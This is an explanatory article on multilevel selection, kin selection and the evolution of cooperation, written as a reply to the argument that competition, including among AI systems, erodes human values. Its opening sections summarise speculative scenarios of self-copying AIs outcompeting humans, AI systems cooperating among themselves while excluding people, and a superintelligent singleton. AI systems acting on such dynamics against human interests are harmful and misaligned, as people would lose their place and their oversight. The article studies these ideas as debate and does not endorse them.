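# Multilevel selection and the evolution of cooperation as a reply to the claim that competition erodes values

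## The claim that competition erodes values, and the evolutionary reply

Multilevel selection is natural selection acting simultaneously among individuals within groups and among the groups themselves. Biologists use it and related theories to explain how cooperation evolves, for instance why some animals feed or defend others, or why the cells of a body limit their own growth. The same theories figure in a debate about the long-term future. Some writers make the *erosion argument*, which holds that unrestrained competition removes any value that reduces its holder's reproductive success, and that competition involving artificial intelligence (AI) would remove whatever such values remain. Others give the *evolutionary reply* that selection also favours cooperation and the values that sustain it, so competition need not erode them.

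### Selection and the cost of helping

For selection to occur, individuals must differ, their offspring or copies must inherit the differences, and those differences must cause some variants to leave more offspring or copies than others. Genetic inheritance is only one way of meeting these conditions. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, include molecules, cells, viruses and humans among the individuals that can make up an evolving population, and they apply the same mathematics to the spread of ideas and behaviours. The *fitness* of a unit is the expected number of copies or offspring it leaves, whether it is a gene, an organism, a group, a custom or an AI system.

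Small differences in fitness are enough to change the makeup of a population. A variant that begins as one individual in a thousand, and leaves 1 per cent more copies per generation than its rivals, makes up half the population after about 700 generations. That takes more than 17,000 years in humans, but less than two years in software that copies itself daily.

Helping seems hard to explain on these terms. *Cooperation* means taking on a cost c so that another individual, or the group, gains a benefit b. *Altruism* is the narrower case in which cooperating lowers the actor's own lifetime fitness relative to others in its group. Someone who lends a neighbour a ladder and borrows a drill a month later has cooperated, probably at no lasting loss. A bird whose alarm call draws the hawk to itself, and that gets nothing back, is an altruist. The 2013 article *Evolution of Cooperation* observes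 that selection should rule out acts that harm the actor and strengthen its competitors. Yet biologists find cooperation nearly everywhere they look, from ant colonies to plants and their pollinators.

The *donation game* reduces the difficulty to two numbers. Two players meet once. Each can cooperate, which costs it c and gives the other player b, or defect, which costs nothing and gives nothing. A *defector*, in general, takes the benefits of others' cooperation without paying the cost. With b = 3 and c = 1, the player choosing the row receives:

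| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | −1 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 0 |

Defecting brings 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 0 instead of −1 against a defector, so the player gains exactly c either way. If both players defect for this reason, they get nothing, when they could have had 2 each. A *social dilemma* is a situation in which each player does better by defecting, though all do better if all cooperate. *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (2026) uses the donation game because it shows clearly how individual advantage can lead a population to a collectively worse result. Mutual cooperation earns each player b − c, which shrinks as the cost approaches the benefit. At c = b, as *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) points out, cooperation only moves payoff from one player to the other,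 and no strategy can make it a best reply, however long its memory.

Now let the payoffs decide who reproduces. In a large population where individuals meet at random and a fraction p of them cooperate, a defector receives 3p on average and a cooperator 3p − 1. The gap is 1 at every value of p, so cooperators gain no ground on defectors by being common. In a small population they do slightly worse still. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) derives the cooperator's payoff minus the defector's, in a population of N, as

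−(c + b/(N − 1)),

which for 101 individuals comes to −1.03. The extra 0.03 arises because a cooperator cannot be its own partner, and so has one cooperator fewer to meet than a defector has.

Suppose that each individual leaves five offspring plus its payoff from the game, that offspring behave as their parents did, and that cooperators start at 90 per cent of the population. Cooperators fall below half in the fifteenth generation and below a tenth in the twenty-seventh, by which time the average payoff has dropped from 1.8 to about 0.2. This happens without any individual changing its behaviour, because defectors leave more offspring.

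The result depends on partners meeting at random, meeting only once, and all competing in a single pool. Each theory behind the evolutionary reply works by changing at least one of these assumptions.

### The erosion argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early and careful statement of the argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution will probably keep leading somewhere good because it has so far produced minds, knowledge and longer lives. Bostrom thinks this record is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if life had died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it arose, anyone able to consider the question would live on one of the others and see a past of unbroken success. He adds that even if the trend was inevitable until now, it could still reverse.

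He describes two ways this might happen. Both involve *uploads*, human minds copied into computers. In the first, uploads outsource their arithmetic, then their language, and finally their decisions to specialised modules. Those who keep doing these things themselves are less efficient and lose out. The resulting economy is rich and intricate but may contain no conscious beings. In the second, consciousness survives, but those who work nonstop at repetitive tasks have the highest fitness, and humour, love, art and play disappear because they take time.

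Bostrom argues that this has not happened already because humans are in an evolutionary disequilibrium. Most people do not try to have as many children as they could support, and a child takes about 15 years to mature. Uploads and AI systems could copy themselves almost instantly, and their population might double in days. No economy grows that fast, so average income would fall towards subsistence, where a taste for poetry would use up scarce resources. He considers whether such tastes might last as costly signals, as a peacock's tail advertises the bird's health. But much display in nature serves sexual selection, and uploads would not reproduce sexually. Display would also be unnecessary if an auditor could inspect a mind directly. And some costly signals are wasteful, so their survival would not be reassuring.

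Late in the paper, Bostrom makes the argument that bears most directly on multilevel selection. If a community taxes everyone else to protect its *eudaemonic agents*, his term for those that keep their consciousness and their hobbies, communities without that policy will overtake it unless the policy also happens to maximise its output. Selection then acts between communities, so competition between groups is part of the threat. Bostrom concludes that only a *singleton* could control the process, meaning a world order with one decision-making power at the top and therefore no rivals. It might be a world government, a stable alliance, or even a moral code that enforces itself. He does not predict that the bad scenarios will happen. He argues that nobody has strong grounds for assuming that they are, or are not, the default, and that if they are, a singleton is the only remedy.

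Ten years later the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published the most widely read version of the argument, the essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Moloch is an ancient god associated with child sacrifice. Alexander takes the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and uses it for the logic of systems that no one can change alone, even if everyone in them hates them. His fourteen examples include arms races, sweatshops, cancer and the publication habits of scientists.

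One of the fourteen examples is an island that rats have newly settled. At first food is plentiful, and the rats spend their spare time making art. Their numbers grow until food runs short. A sect that gives up art to forage then loses slightly fewer of its members in each generation, and eventually no rat makes art. Rats that eat sparingly to save the island's nuts also lose out, because their rivals eat what they leave. In the terms of the donation game, each frugal rat gives up c and the whole island shares the benefit b.

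Alexander draws a general rule from such cases. When a competition rewards one thing, and someone finds a way to get more of it by sacrificing another value, those who make the sacrifice prosper and the rest must follow or disappear. The competitors end up in about the same relative positions as before, but without the value they sacrificed.

He says four things keep the process from running at full strength today. The first is excess resources. A dead whale that sinks to the sea floor gives the first scavengers more food than they need until others arrive, and he thinks the present age resembles that interval. The second is physical limits. A starved slave does less work, so cruelty stops being profitable before it reaches the worst an owner could do. The third is what he calls utility maximization. Firms have to satisfy customers and attract workers, and politicians have to satisfy voters,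 so some competitions reward serving human values. The fourth is coordination, by which he means enforced laws as well as the customs and reputations that discourage cheating.

Alexander thinks technology threatens all four. Minds that copy themselves can use up any surplus, and machines need no sleep. A coffee plantation that can buy robots no longer has to offer wages that people will accept, and people without wages cannot be customers either. New tools may well improve coordination, but coordination works only while the coordinators hold most of the force, and they would not hold it against a superintelligent AI. He therefore wants a remedy close to Bostrom's, a superintelligence that shares human values and stands above all competition. Beren Millidge's *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) considers the other possibility, a world of many competing AIs.

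The evolutionary reply must address two different processes, strategic dilemmas and pure selection. In a strategic dilemma such as an arms race, the parties choose what to do, and all of them would accept an enforceable agreement to stop. Under pure selection, whatever leaves more copies of itself spreads, whether or not anyone chooses anything.

In a 2025 talk published as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith complains that Alexander's essay does not separate two problems: races that leave every participant worse off, and competition that puts good values at a disadvantage even when it doesn't leave everyone worse off. To illustrate the second, he imagines "locusts", agents that want only to consume and expand. A machine bent on making paperclips would agree not to burn galaxies in a race to reach the next one, since it needs the material,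 but locusts would have no reason to agree because they like burning galaxies.

### The evolutionary reply

One reply is that competition is never as fierce as the argument assumes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019) that perfect competition does not exist in the real world and that life has turned out fairly well. The evolutionary reply makes the bolder claim that even strong competition can favour those who cooperate.

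*Moloch and multi-level selection*, a short post by a newcomer to the forum LessWrong, is an early and plain version of the evolutionary reply. The newcomer points out that competition happens at many scales at once, among cells, people, tribes and nations, and that a choice that wins at one scale may lose at another. The post illustrates this with a made-up history of Greece. Selfish individuals do well inside Sparta, and altruists are common in Athens. When the two cities fight, the Spartan generals cannot agree on a plan and their tribe dies. Athens then goes a thousand years without selection for strong, competitive individuals, until ferocious Macedonians overrun it. In another telling, a Trojan scouting ship frightens the two cities into an uneasy truce, while Troy offers gold to any Greek who will betray the rest.

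So the post holds out no steady growth of kindness. Its claim is that altruism is a "natural adaptation" which exists in balance with selfishness, and that the balance shifts with circumstances. It goes on to argue that people's idea of the good adapts as well. If hierarchical tribes of 250 outlast looser tribes of 50, selection will favour people who are happy in hierarchical tribes of 250. From this the newcomer concludes that, a short list of existential threats aside, extreme worry is out of place. (A commenter supplied a link to *Studies on Slack*, a later essay by Alexander himself on competition at two levels, and the newcomer judged it the better exposition.)

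Stated in full, the evolutionary reply needs five premises.

1. *Selection favours cooperators under known conditions.* Any explanation has to show how cooperation can spread where everyone defects, and what then keeps cheats from taking over; *Cooperators Unite! Assortative linking promotes cooperation particularly for medium sized associations* sets out these two tasks. The usual candidates, which *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* lists after the biologist Martin Nowak, are kinship, repeated meetings, reputation, clustering in networks and competition between groups.
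2. *Those conditions explain much of human cooperation.* A mechanism can work on paper, or in ants, and still account for little of what people do for one another.
3. *The conditions will hold among AI systems.* These can copy themselves, change quickly and merge in ways that organisms cannot, so the premise does not follow from the biology.
4. *The resulting cooperation will include humans.* AI systems might cooperate closely with each other and leave people out, a possibility that the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has pressed.
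5. *What is selected is worth having.* The modules in Bostrom's first scenario cooperate very well, and there may be nobody among them to enjoy it.

The sections that follow test these premises in order, beginning with the arithmetic of selection within and between groups.

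## Selection within groups and between groups

In a well-mixed population playing the donation game, the share of cooperators falls however common they are. If the population is instead divided into groups, some with many more cooperators than others, their share can fall inside every group and still rise in the population as a whole. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson gave the standard worked example in *Unto Others* (1998).

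### Two groups of a hundred

Two groups have 100 members each. The first has 20 altruists and the second has 80. An individual who neither gives nor receives help leaves 10 offspring. Each altruist leaves one fewer offspring because it helps (c = 1), and its help adds five offspring shared equally among the other 99 members (b = 5). An altruist in the first group gets help from 19 others and leaves 10 − 1 + 19 × 5/99 = 9.96 offspring. A defector in that group gets help from all 20 altruists, gives none, and leaves 10 + 20 × 5/99 = 11.01.

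| | First group | Second group | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Altruists before** | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| **Offspring per altruist** | 9.96 | 12.99 | 12.38 |
| **Offspring per defector** | 11.01 | 14.04 | 11.62 |
| **Total offspring** | 1,080 | 1,320 | 2,400 |
| **Altruists after** | 18.4% | 78.7% | 51.6% |

In each group, a defector leaves about 1.05 more offspring than an altruist. But across the whole population, the average altruist leaves more offspring than the average defector, because four in five altruists live in the group where help is plentiful. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

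The gain doesn't last if the groups stay apart. If each territory can feed only 100 animals, the extra offspring of the second group die, the two groups are the same size again, and altruists are down to 48.6 per cent after one generation. If both groups can grow without limit, the second outgrows the first and the overall share of altruists climbs for a while, to about 59 per cent in the eighth generation. But defectors are meanwhile spreading inside the second group, so by about the seventeenth generation altruists are back below half, and they then decline towards zero.

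Sober and Wilson's altruists escape this because the groups dissolve before the losses within them outweigh the gain between them. The offspring mix and form new groups, and the cycle starts again with 51.6 per cent altruists. The new groups must also differ widely in their share of altruists. If the offspring form groups of 100 at random, altruists fall to about 49.5 per cent in the next round, which more than cancels the earlier gain.

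### The Price equation

In the early 1970s, George Price published a general way to separate the two effects. Let sₖ be group k's share of the population, pₖ the fraction of its members who are altruists, and wₖ the average number of offspring per member. For the whole population, P is the fraction of altruists and W is the average number of offspring per member.

After reproduction, group k's share of all offspring is sₖwₖ/W. Altruists make up pₖ + Δpₖ of that share, where Δpₖ is the change inside the group. Adding up the groups gives the new overall fraction:

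P′ = Σ sₖwₖ(pₖ + Δpₖ) / W

Multiply both sides by W, then subtract WP:

W ΔP = [Σ sₖwₖpₖ − WP] + Σ sₖwₖΔpₖ

The bracket is an average of products minus a product of averages, which is the definition of a covariance. The last sum is an average, weighted by group size. So

W ΔP = Cov(wₖ, pₖ) + E(wₖΔpₖ).

The covariance term measures selection between groups. It is positive when groups with more altruists leave more offspring per member. The second term measures the change within groups, which altruism makes negative.

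In the example, the fraction of altruists in each group differs from the average by 0.3, and the number of offspring differs from the average of 12 by 1.2 (10.8 and 13.2). The covariance is therefore 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36. The within-group term is −0.168. Adding the two terms gives 0.192, and dividing by W = 12 gives a rise of 0.016 in the fraction of altruists, which is the 1.6 percentage points in the table.

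Price's equation is bookkeeping and holds for any population, whatever the causes at work. It becomes informative once there is a rule for the fitnesses. With the rule used here and groups of equal size n, altruism spreads when

(b − c) × Var(pₖ) > (c + b/(n − 1)) × average of pₖ(1 − pₖ).

The outcome therefore depends on how much the groups differ. If the groups had started with 40 and 60 altruists instead of 20 and 80, the between-group term would have been only 0.04, compared with a loss of 0.25 within groups, and altruists would have dropped to 48.2 per cent.

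Random grouping gives a variance among groups of P(1 − P)/n. With this variance, every term containing b in the equation cancels, leaving W ΔP = −cP(1 − P). Altruists who help only others therefore become less common, no matter how large the benefit b is. To spread, they need *assortment*, the tendency of cooperators to interact with other cooperators more often than chance. Biologists measure assortment as relatedness, and family ties are only one source of it.

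### Groups that multiply

The two groups in Sober and Wilson's example contribute individuals to a common pool and disappear, leaving no daughter groups. In other models, groups reproduce by splitting or founding colonies, and a group's fitness is the number of daughter groups it leaves. John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler drew this distinction in 1988, and biologists now call the two kinds multilevel selection 1 (fitter groups produce more individuals) and multilevel selection 2 (fitter groups produce more groups). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) quotes their view that failing to separate the different goals of such research had "generated needless controversy". The same article distinguishes selection among groups from adaptation in groups. Groups can undergo selection without evolving new mechanisms of their own, just as dark moths became common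 in sooty districts without evolving a new organ. Such mechanisms evolve more easily where groups leave daughter groups that resemble them, as organisms leave offspring.

Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak analysed a model of the second sort in 2006. A population consists of m groups, each with at most n members. Individuals play the donation game inside their group and reproduce in proportion to their payoff, and their offspring stay in the group. When a group outgrows its limit, it usually loses a random member. Occasionally it splits in two instead, and one of the other groups, chosen at random, dies out to make room. Groups of cooperators fill up faster, so they split more often. Selection favours cooperation in this model if

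b/c > 1 + n/m.

"Favours" here means that the descendants of a single cooperator are more likely to take over the whole population than by chance alone. The rule assumes that payoffs affect reproduction only slightly, that there are many groups, that nobody migrates, and that splits are rare enough for each group to become all cooperators or all defectors between them. With b/c = 5 and groups of 100, selection favours cooperators only if there are more than 25 groups.

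Migration makes the condition harder to meet. If a group sends out z migrants on average during its lifetime, the right-hand side becomes 1 + z + n/m. In the same example, one migrant raises the requirement to more than 33 groups, and with four migrants no number of groups is enough. *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups* (Cooney, Levin and colleagues, 2022) presents a related threshold for a wider class of games. That threshold also rises with group size and falls with the number of groups.

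### From Darwin's tribes to the revival

The idea is far older than the mathematics. In *The Descent of Man* (1871) Charles Darwin noted that a high standard of morality does little or nothing for a man and his children compared with others in his tribe. More such men would nevertheless give "an immense advantage to one tribe over another". As Wilson and Wilson (2008), in *Rethinking the Theoretical Foundation of Sociobiology*, tell the story, the founders of mathematical population genetics saw the problem as Darwin had, but many other biologists did not. They assumed that animals do what is good for the group or the species and didn't ask what kind of selection could have produced such behaviour. (David Sloan Wilson and Edward O. Wilson write as advocates of group selection, and their history should be read with that in mind.)

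In a 1962 book, the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals gauge how crowded they are and hold back from breeding before they exhaust their food. In effect, he expected evolution to produce Scott Alexander's frugal rats. He knew that frugal breeders would lose out within their own group, but he supposed that selection between groups would usually outweigh the loss. He interpreted a vast range of social behaviour this way without measuring selection at either level in any particular case.

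George C. Williams replied in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). He agreed that only selection between groups could explain an adaptation for the good of the group, but he defended the thesis that such adaptations "do not, in fact, exist". Part of his case was that selection between groups is slower than selection between individuals, because groups are fewer and die out less often. If, for example, altruists leave 1 per cent fewer offspring than defectors and groups last 50 generations, the ratio of altruists to defectors inside a group falls by about 40 per cent before the group is replaced, and competition between groups must make up that loss each time. Williams also argued, on grounds of parsimony, that biologists have no reason to invoke group selection where selection among individuals can explain a behaviour.

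John Maynard Smith made the other main objection, that defectors get into groups of cooperators. In his 1964 haystack model, mice live in separate haystacks, each founded by a single fertilised female. They breed there for several generations before the young disperse, mate and settle new stacks. Maynard Smith assumed that aggressive mice completely replace timid ones in any stack that contains both. Timid mice then survive only in stacks that had no aggressive founders, and a little mixing is enough to eliminate them.

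In *Tooby Edge on THE FALSE ALLURE OF GROUP SELECTION*, Tooby (2023), a critic of group selection, says that correcting the habit of explaining traits by their benefit to the group was the "most important advance in evolutionary biology since Darwin". He thinks the habit did comparable damage in the human sciences. He gives the example of the anthropologist Marvin Harris, who explained warfare and male supremacy as population control that benefited the group.

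The revival began in the 1970s, chiefly with David Sloan Wilson, who later collaborated with Sober. They accepted Williams's logic but disputed his estimate of the relative strength of selection within and between groups. Maynard Smith had assumed that defectors take over every mixed group completely, and Wilson's 1987 simulations dropped that assumption. Altruists still declined within each group, but the better groups grew exponentially, and selection between groups remained significant even when 10 or 15 generations passed between dispersals. In the two-group example, altruists likewise gain for eight generations before their losses within groups outweigh the gains.

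Early models had also assumed that groups differ only because of chance differences in their founders. In a 2004 simulation by Justin Werfel and Yaneer Bar-Yam, animals live on a grid and signal when they are crowded, and they may or may not respond to the signal by breeding less. Cheats who ignore it do well locally, then destroy their food supply and themselves. Prudent breeders persist in the population as a whole because the interactions break it up into patches. Wynne-Edwards's proposal therefore works in a simulation where movement is limited, but he was wrong to suppose that it holds generally.

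Wilson and Wilson cite two experiments with microbes in which selection occurred without anyone choosing the winners. One strain of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* uses energy to make a polymer that holds a floating mat together, giving the cells access to oxygen. Cells that make no polymer spread through the mat until it sinks, but the producers survive in the wider population because mats with more of them stay afloat longer. Benjamin Kerr and colleagues (2006) grew bacteria and a virus that attacks them in plates of 96 wells, using a robot to carry samples between wells. When migration was local, slow-killing strains of the virus outcompeted faster-killing ones, which tended to run out of hosts before they could reach a fresh well.

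The evidence is more circumstantial among larger animals. Some lionesses regularly lead the defence of a territory while others hang back. Despite a thorough search, a field study found no private benefit to the leaders. Wilson and Wilson think selection between prides is the most likely explanation, but they infer this by elimination, so their case is weaker if they have overlooked an alternative.

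### Beetles and hens

In the best-known experiments, the experimenter chose which groups would reproduce. Michael Wade, in work published in 1976 and 1977, kept flour beetles in small separate populations, 48 per treatment, and started each with 16 adults. Every 37 days he counted the adults. In one treatment he divided the largest population into as many new sets of 16 founders as it would supply, then did the same with the next largest, and continued until he had 48 new populations. In another he followed the same procedure starting from the smallest. In the control treatment every population founded exactly one successor, so selection could operate only within populations.

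The control populations shrank from over 200 adults to about 50 in nine rounds, which Wade attributed to strong selection among individuals. The populations he selected as groups diverged from the controls within three or four rounds, at times by more than 200 per cent. In another treatment, he removed populations at random and let the survivors recolonise. Even this turned a large part of the total variation into differences between populations, which group selection requires.

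Wade selected for small beetle populations in the experiment. Some of the low-number populations ate more of each other's eggs and young than the controls did, others developed more slowly, and others laid fewer eggs. Averaged over the treatment, the adults ate fewer eggs and larvae than the control adults. A popular account says that believers in group selection expected the beetles to restrain their breeding and that the beetles became cannibals instead, but cannibalism was only one of several results, and restraint was another. Wade's explanation was that a population can stay small in many ways. Selection for low numbers favored whatever variation happened to produce them. Competition between human groups would likewise favor whatever makes a group win, which may or may not be kindness among its members.

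William Muir successfully used selection between groups to breed laying hens. Hens crowded into cages peck one another, often fatally, and a breeder who picks the best individual layer may be picking an aggressive bird. Starting in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns, Muir caged the daughters of each father together and kept or rejected each family as a unit. Annual mortality fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the third. Average survival over the year rose from 169 to 348 days, and eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. By the fourth generation, the group-caged hens were dying at about the same rate as unselected hens caged alone.

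Few breeding programmes have produced so much change so quickly, and the speed surprised Muir. The cage-mates were sisters or half-sisters, however, so kinship could explain the result equally well. Still, the result shows that choosing productive groups can remove a harmful behaviour that choosing productive individuals might encourage.

Charles Goodnight, a student of Wade's, reviewed the laboratory work in the 1990s and concluded that selection between groups had been effective in every experiment, according to ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*. Later results are more mixed. Bashey and Lively (2009) ran three selection experiments on parasitic nematodes and got a response to group selection in one. Dimond (2014), in *Three Perspectives on Multilevel Selection*, kept parasitic wasps in vials of five females and bred from the vials that produced the most offspring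 relative to the hosts available. The number of offspring did not rise, although the sex ratio changed. Dimond points out that whether this counts as failed group selection depends on the definition of "group", since some definitions exclude five wasps in a vial.

Experimenters can make selection between groups as strong as they like, but there is less evidence about its strength in nature. Philson, Martin and Blumstein (2025), in *Multilevel selection on individual and group social behaviour in the wild*, used 19 years of records on yellow-bellied marmots to compare how an animal's own social behaviour and the social structure of its group affected its fitness. They found selection at both levels, but only for certain components of fitness and stages of life. As Bashey and Lively had warned, such analyses can show that group traits affect fitness, but not that a population will evolve in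 response.

### How far competition between groups can go

Suppose, then, that competition between groups is strong. Daniel Cooney and his co-workers have studied how much cooperation it can sustain. They imagine very many large groups and follow f, the density of groups in which a fraction p of members cooperate. For the donation game their equation is

∂f/∂t = ∂/∂p [c p(1 − p) f] + λ f [G(p) − Ḡ].

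The first term on the right describes defectors spreading within each group, which pushes every group towards p = 0. The second describes groups replacing other groups with copies of themselves. G(p) is the average payoff in a group with a fraction p of cooperators, and Ḡ is the average over the whole population, so groups that do better than average become more common. The number λ is the strength of competition between groups relative to competition within them.

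The outcome also depends on a number θ, which is larger the scarcer nearly all-cooperator groups are at the start. (θ = 1 if groups are spread evenly over all compositions.) Those groups matter because within-group selection only ever moves a group downwards, so the top of the range has to resupply everything below it. Defection drains the top at a rate θc, while its higher payoff lets it grow, relative to the rest, at a rate λ(G(1) − Ḡ). The population settles where the two rates are equal:

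Ḡ = G(1) − θc/λ.

Cooperation survives only if this exceeds the payoff of a group of defectors, which for the donation game means b/c > 1 + θ/λ. With b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 1, an all-cooperator group earns 2. If λ is 0.5 or less, every group ends up with only defectors and earns nothing. The average payoff is 1 at λ = 1 and 1.9 at λ = 10.

Cooperators who give less can be better for the population. Cooney and colleagues examine a game in which a player who puts in effort e, against a partner who puts in effort e′, receives (a − e)e′. With a = 10, everyone does best if everyone puts in 5, for a payoff of 25 each. But if these cooperators compete with defectors who put in nothing, at λ = θ, the cooperators vanish because defectors gain too much by exploiting them. Cooperators who put in 2.5 survive, and the population averages 12.5, the highest payoff that any level of effort can sustain at that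 strength of competition. This result is mixed for the erosion argument, because competition between groups preserves some cooperation but not the level that would be best for everyone.

Stronger competition closes that gap, but not the one that arises in games where a group does best with a mixture of cooperators and defectors. For instance, a few sentries may be enough, and more would only duplicate their work. If b = 3 and c = 1 as before, and two cooperators who meet each lose 1.5 because their efforts overlap, a group's average payoff is 2p − 1.5p². It peaks at 0.67 when two-thirds cooperate and is only 0.5 when everyone does.

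However strong competition between groups (λ) becomes, the population's average payoff cannot exceed 0.5. Groups with two-thirds cooperators do best, but defectors spread in them and in every copy they make, so new ones have to come from groups that are nearly all cooperators, whose payoff is 0.5. If the population averaged more than that, these source groups would dwindle. As λ grows without limit, the groups gather at the other composition with a payoff of 0.5, where one-third cooperate, half the best proportion. *Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection* (2021) traces this "shadow of lower-level selection" to the conflict between what benefits the group and what benefits the individual defector.

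*Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation* (2019) examines whether matching like with like, or rewarding cooperators in kind, can remove the shadow of lower-level selection. Cooney and colleagues find that these mechanisms usually make cooperation easier to sustain alongside group competition, and that in a few cases the combination reaches the collective optimum. In the sentry example, the gap disappears once cooperators have a two-thirds chance of being matched with other cooperators. This happens because a mixed group, whose cooperators now mostly duplicate one another's work, can no longer earn 0.67, while an all-cooperator group still earns 0.5.

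## Kin selection and the dispute over whether it differs from group selection

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton published a condition for the spread of altruism that makes no mention of groups. Selection favours a gene for helping if

rb > c,

where b and c are the benefit and cost of helping, as before, and r is the *relatedness* of helper and recipient. Hamilton put r at one-half for full siblings, one-quarter for half-siblings and one-eighth for cousins. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane had reportedly joked that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins, which is exactly where rb equals c. John Maynard Smith, who devised the haystack model, named the process *kin selection*: a trait spreads at least partly because of its effects on its bearer's relatives. The theory predicts that organisms will direct costly help mainly towards relatives. According to Birch and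 Okasha (2015), in *Kin Selection and Its Critics*, studies of microbes, insects and vertebrates have amply confirmed this.

### Relatedness as a statistic

Hamilton first defined r by shared ancestry, but theorists now treat it as a statistical measure of how much better than chance one individual's trait predicts the same trait in those it affects. Score each individual p = 1 if it is an altruist and p = 0 if it is not, and let q be the fraction of altruists among the others it interacts with. Then

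r = Cov(p, q) / Var(p).

With only two types, relatedness (r) equals the fraction of an altruist's partners who are altruists minus the same fraction for a defector. If a gene for altruism is rare and each carrier inherits it from a parent with a single copy, half of a carrier's siblings also carry it, but hardly any of a non-carrier's siblings do, so r is one-half. Shared ancestry is the most common cause of such a difference, but a shared habitat preference or a signal by which altruists recognise one another can also produce it.

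In the preceding section's two groups of 100, r was above zero even though the example did not involve family ties. On average, 67.7 per cent of an altruist's group-mates were altruists, compared with 32.3 per cent of a defector's, so r was about 0.354. With b = 5 and c = 1, rb − c is 0.77, the gap between the average altruist's 12.38 offspring and the average defector's 11.62. Multiplying this gap by the variance of the trait (0.25) gives 0.192, the same total as in the Price equation calculation that separated selection between groups from selection within them.

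| | Gain | Loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kin calculation** | 0.442 (help received, rb × variance) | −0.25 (cost of helping, c × variance) | 0.192 |
| **Group calculation** | 0.36 (between groups) | −0.168 (within groups) | 0.192 |

The rule also gives the break-even point, r = c/b = 0.2. Altruists would still have gained if one group had started with 27 altruists and the other with 73, but not with 28 and 72. When groups form at random, r is zero, so altruists could not gain there.

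The two calculations agree because r measures how much groups differ. Frank (2024), in *Natural selection at multiple scales*, expresses r as the share of a trait's total variance that lies between groups. In the example this share is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36, slightly above 0.354 because a group's average includes the individual.

Families are also groups in this sense. In *Master Class*, a published conversation with the philosopher Jonathan Birch, David Sloan Wilson gives the example of a large brood of siblings, half of them altruists, with b = 3 and c = 1. The altruists gain 0.5 each and their selfish siblings gain 1.5, so altruism declines within the family. It still spreads overall because nearly all other selfish individuals live in families without altruists and gain nothing. Hamilton originally saw his theory as an alternative to group selection, but he changed his mind after seeing Price's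 equation and said so in a 1975 paper.

### The mathematical dispute

Birch and Okasha report that most theorists now accept that kin and group selection are equivalent ways of calculating how gene frequencies change. *Price's equation made clear* goes further, calling the decades of argument "largely over nothing".

Even so, in 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson, who had once supported kin selection, attacked it in *Nature*. Their main target was *inclusive fitness*, Hamilton's method of crediting offspring to the individuals whose behaviour produced them. An individual's inclusive fitness leaves out the offspring it owes to its neighbours' help and adds the offspring its own help gives them, weighted by relatedness, r. The three critics wrote that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds" and that inclusive fitness had no advantage over ordinary fitness. In 2011, 137 researchers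 signed a reply accusing them of misunderstanding the theory and misrepresenting the evidence.

Birch and Okasha think that both sides were right, because they meant different versions of Hamilton's rule. In the special version, b and c are payoffs fixed in advance, and the rule is exact only if the effects of helping simply add up. In the general version, b and c are the slopes of a straight-line model fitted to data on everyone's traits and offspring, and the rule is always true. Most biologists use a third version, an approximation for weak selection.

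The difference shows up when cooperation works only jointly. Suppose that hunters meet in pairs and that joining the hunt costs one offspring. If both join, each gains four, and a lone hunter catches nothing. Let r be 0.1 and let P be the fraction of the population who join. A joiner then meets another joiner with probability 0.1 + 0.9P, so joining pays if

4(0.1 + 0.9P) > 1,

which means once more than a sixth of the population joins. No fixed b and c in rb > c can describe a trait that declines when rare and spreads when common. The general version copes by refitting both numbers to each population. At 10 per cent joiners it gives b = 0.69 and c = 0.31. At 50 per cent it gives b = 2 and c = −1, so the "cost" has turned into a gain although nothing about the hunt has changed.

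The economist Matthijs van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, builds a family of rules to deal with this. The right rule for the hunters has a separate term for the benefit that arises only when both cooperate, and its b and c stay constant. He points out that even a much cruder rule, which lumps every effect together as the gene's effect on its own carrier, always gets the direction of selection right, so this cannot be a reason to prefer Hamilton's version. The better test is whether the fitted numbers stay the same as the population changes. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, welcomes the new framework but notes that, like the old one, it describes a change already known and does not predict one.

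Van Veelen (2020), in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, argues that kin selection and group selection differ. On this argument, when one member's cooperation matters only if enough others cooperate, no meaningful values of b and c make Hamilton's rule predict correctly in every case whether selection favors cooperation, though a group model can still describe the situation. Birch and Okasha had already answered an earlier form of the argument. They replied that it shows a difference between the special version of Hamilton's rule and the group calculation, but that the general version still matches. Their reply seems right, though it doesn't address van Veelen's objection that the b and c this requires are not meaningful. The dispute doesn't affect the two-group example, where the effects of helping simply add up.

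The 2010 paper also offered a new model of how sterile workers evolve in insects such as ants. Queller, Rong and Liao (2015) examined the model in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?* and concluded that it neither refuted kin selection nor added new insight. Nowak and a colleague answered that they had never meant relatedness was unimportant, only that when it is high and constant, other factors decide which species evolve workers. Queller and his co-authors reply that this is obvious from Hamilton's rule, since only b and c can then vary.

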